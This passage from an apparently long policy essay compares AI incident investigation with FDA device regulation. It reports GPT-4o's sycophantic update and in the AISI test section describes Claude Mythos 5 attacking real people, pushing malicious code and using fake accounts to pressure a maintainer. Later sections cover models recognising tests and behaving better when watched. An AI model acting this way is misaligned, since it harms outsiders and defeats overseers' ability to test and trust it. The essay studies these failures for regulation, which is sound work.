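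OpenAI was more specific about why it had missed the fault. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. It has since promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release. Like the spell-check in Tartal's training talk, this corrective action targets the process that let the error through. It could prevent another sycophantic release even if OpenAI never learns exactly which change made the model sycophantic.

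The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticized OpenAI's first explanation as thin, but compared the later one to a good postmortem of a service outage. The later explanation is unusually informative compared with the device records. The FDA's public record of the Caption AI recall, for example, has no account of how the maker's tests missed the fault.

### Three faults that degraded Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that answers from Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, so the company did not start investigating until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults.

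| Fault | Began | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs | Corrected the routing on 4 September |
| Server setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer | Reversed the change on 2 September |
| Compiler error | Late August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Reversed the change on 4 and 12 September, then replaced the method |

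At first, the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and two days later, in the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

All of these faults were in ordinary software rather than in the models' weights, so engineers could read the code, and they wrote a small program that reproduced the compiler error. They still had trouble, because the error came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

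Anthropic had also removed a protection because it thought it had found the root cause. In December 2024 its engineers noticed the software dropping the most probable word and added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to two parts of the calculation using different levels of numerical precision, fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a separate error in the method for finding the most probable words. Unlike the Therac-25's maker after the Hamilton accident, the engineers had tested their explanation, but it was incomplete.

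Anthropic believed the compiler error had affected Sonnet 4 but could never reproduce it there, and reversed the change as a precaution. It also could not say how much each fault had contributed to the complaints. Its privacy rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations, so they often could not examine the answers people were complaining about.

A later investigation more closely resembles the experiment with the scanner's filter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes another decline to three product changes. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. At first, neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the decline. The engineers then removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one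 did, and one set of tests showed that the length limit had reduced performance by 3%. They withdrew the instruction at once, without having to explain why it made the model worse at programming.

### A model that targeted outsiders during a test

The hardest recent case concerns a model's actions rather than the quality of its answers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment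 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst of them, an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

The open connection, the missing safeguards and the model's tendencies all helped cause the incident, and changing any one of them might have prevented it. AISI first improved the security and monitoring of its test environment, and open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. These protections, like the Therac-25's hardware shut-off, do not depend on understanding why the system acted as it did.

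The institute then recreated the test in simulation and varied the situation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasons were therefore a poor guide to why it attacked. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, which suggests that the cause is not peculiar to Anthropic's training, but they did not identify it.

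Any repair would be slow to verify. If a new version behaved well in all 43 test runs, the testers could be 95% confident only that the true rate of misbehaviour was below about 7%.

### Change plans and version records

A frontier developer with a change plan like those the FDA authorizes would list its expected updates in advance, with the tests each must pass. The FDA also has device makers consider how changes affect one another and what they do together. This practice seems directly useful for frontier models, because OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it thinks the combination caused the GPT-4o problem.

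The EU code contains the nearest existing duty. A developer must explain in a "Model Report" why it considers the model's risks acceptable. If it plans a change that would materially undermine that explanation, it must repeat the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The EU's AI Office receives the update but does not authorize the change. According to Brookings, California requires developers to publish a report before releasing or modifying a frontier model.

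The main objection to authorizing changes is that there are too many of them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and Anthropic weakened Claude Code with two sentences in a prompt. If every such edit needed permission, urgent repairs would have to wait too. A plan might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because it passed the tests OpenAI had.

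Version records would be easier to require, but they would have to cover the system prompt, the settings and the server software as well as the weights. A record of the weights alone would have been useless in the Claude cases, because the same weights gave good answers on one server and bad ones on another. The compiler error also depended on how many requests the hardware was processing together. Under the EU code, developers must keep a description of the model's architecture and of its place in their products for at least ten years after release, but they do not have to keep the weights. Keeping every version would weaken security, because each stored copy is one more that someone could steal.

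### Evidence and trend reports

Device makers should keep the input and output of any case that goes wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has a similar concern about AI incidents in general. It thinks early signs are easily lost or overwritten before the company learns of the incident, so companies should record relevant information continuously. Signatories of the EU code must keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years.

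Privacy is a stronger objection to storing chatbot conversations than to storing medical images, which hospitals already keep under confidentiality rules. People tell chatbots about their marriages and their employers, and a duty to store every conversation would create a dangerous archive. Anthropic asks users to submit the conversations they complain about. This gives engineers some evidence with the users' consent, but it misses failures that users do not notice. A developer could also keep all conversations briefly and preserve one for longer only if someone reports harm.

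Under trend reporting, AI developers would tell a regulator when minor failures become more frequent. European device makers must report a significant rise in such failures even if no serious incident has occurred. The EU code's version is more limited, because AI developers must report patterns such as near misses only if they are connected to a serious incident.

The Claude faults show how hard such a rise can be to detect. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Nobody would notice that on a test of 1,000 questions, where chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is large enough to notice. The test must also run on the servers customers use, which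 Anthropic now plans to do continuously.

### Coded causes and recalls

If every developer used the same codes for causes, a regulator could see whether failures at different companies had something in common. The codes might distinguish training data, reward signals, system prompts, server software and safeguards that failed. None of the state laws in the table requires such codes, although California and Illinois could use them in their public summaries of incidents. Starting in January 2027, California must publish annual anonymized reports on incidents, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar summaries in Illinois. Sidley notes that California exempts the individual reports from its public records law. Outsiders will therefore depend on the summaries, whereas Americans can search individual reports about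 medical devices.

Codes can also obscure whether anyone knows the cause of a fault. If developers could choose "training", they might use it as device makers use "software design", whether or not they understand the fault. A useful form would therefore also include a field for how the developer tested the cause, with "not tested" as an option.

Recall is the device practice that frontier developers already follow most closely. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone in about a day, as OpenAI did, while a device maker may have to contact hundreds of hospitals. Replacement takes longer when other companies also sell access to the model. Anthropic's correction to its routing was still reaching customers of Amazon's service when Anthropic published its postmortem. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

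Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For medical devices, the FDA also publishes a record of each recall. Requiring frontier developers to report withdrawals for a similar record would add little burden, since they would report only after deciding to act. It might still make some of them hesitate to withdraw a model, because every withdrawal would become news.

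### Where the comparison with devices breaks down

Regulators judge a device's failures against its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no such limit. The closest substitute is a developer's own published standard of behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's standard has a section telling the model not to be sycophantic. In the language of quality systems, the GPT-4o update failed a specified requirement, and an investigator could measure the update against that requirement. But the developer can rewrite its own requirement, whereas a device maker needs a new application if it changes the intended use.

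Outcomes are also harder to count. A biopsy can show whether a tumour detector was right, but no test result shows whether a chatbot should have encouraged someone to leave a job. User ratings are a bad substitute, because users liked the version that flattered them. Programming is closer to medicine in this respect, because a program either passes its tests or fails.

With most devices, a clinician can also catch a bad output before it harms a patient. OpenAI admitted that it had not given enough attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and many of those people ask nobody else. When a model acts on its own, as Mythos 5 did, a human may not see its output until the action is complete.

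The state laws deal mainly with rare disasters, whereas device regulators learn from thousands of smaller failures. According to McDermott, the Illinois triggers for mandatory reports include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither the GPT-4o update nor the Claude faults would obviously have met these tests, so a regulator that received only the mandatory reports might never have seen the cases from which developers learned most.

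### Models that recognize a test

A tumour detector cannot respond to being investigated when an investigator reruns a stored mammogram, but a frontier model may behave differently if its input contains signs of a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

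A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure when this awareness affected behaviour, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did little to estimate whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

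A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two related models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, so the exact numbers matter less than the contrast between the versions.

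If a model recognizes that it is being tested, an investigator could therefore see a large improvement after a repair that fixed nothing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI already disagree about why newer models behaved better in the investigation of the July incident. The improvement could have come from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

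Exact replay largely avoids the problem. If the investigator gives the same version of the model the recorded input under the same settings, the model receives no clue that it did not have the first time. But a model that acts on its own also responds to websites, programs and people, and their later replies are not in the recording. AISI could not let Mythos 5 approach real software maintainers again, so it had to simulate them, and a simulation can contain clues.

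A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In the July incident, the model treated real people as part of a simulation and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test the model can recognize is weaker evidence, which testers could strengthen by comparing the behaviour with records of ordinary use.

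### What interpretability can offer investigators

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might help investigators when a model's written reasoning is unreliable. Anthropic's interpretability team aimed for years to explain neural networks completely, but Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that it has shifted to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the "growing need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis" and public explanation after models misbehave. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves investigators with less to read.

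The team now translates a model's internal activity into text and uses such tools in monitors that run on Anthropic's products, though Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. In an investigation, they could suggest whether a model was responding to signs that it was being tested, or which part of a long input influenced it most. The investigator would still have to test the suggested cause, as with heat maps on medical images.

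Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards practical problems. Two leading teams no longer put complete explanations first, so a law requiring a mechanistic explanation after every incident would demand something developers mostly cannot supply. It might also encourage them to offer convincing but untested explanations.

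### Whether frontier models need an FDA

Andrew Tutt's 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms* proposed an agency that would approve some algorithms before sale. Tutt, a lawyer, argued that courts would struggle to assign blame for the harm such algorithms cause. The TruDi lawsuits support his argument, since one patient had to decide whether to sue before she could see the evidence. The case for examining a product before sale is stronger if investigators often cannot trace a failure afterwards.

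Requiring approval would also give someone outside the company the power to block a release. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts because users seemed to like it. In Britain, outside testing of frontier models depends on the developers' cooperation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic, for the first time, released a model without giving it to the institute. A device maker that skipped a required FDA review would be breaking the law.

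Opponents of requiring government approval before a model's release worry about delay and losing ground to competitors in other countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, but told senators two years later that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Developers have an interest in avoiding such a requirement, but they are right that a slow review could keep a safer version from users.

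The FDA's methods also transfer poorly to frontier models. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to an older product, while developers release new frontier models largely because they can do things the old ones could not. Without an intended use, reviewers would have to decide which of a model's many abilities to test, and the results could be misleading if the model recognized the test. Approval before sale would come too late for some dangers. Mythos 5 targeted outsiders during an evaluation, and a developer can use a model internally for months before selling it.

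A narrower form of approval would avoid some of these problems. Before release, a regulator could check that the developer has saved the new version, can restore the previous one, keeps enough evidence to reproduce a reported failure and has tested for the most dangerous abilities. Reviewers can verify most of this without predicting everything the model might do. They would still need the expertise to judge the tests for dangerous abilities, and an agency can lose that expertise quickly, as the FDA's loss of AI specialists in 2025 shows.
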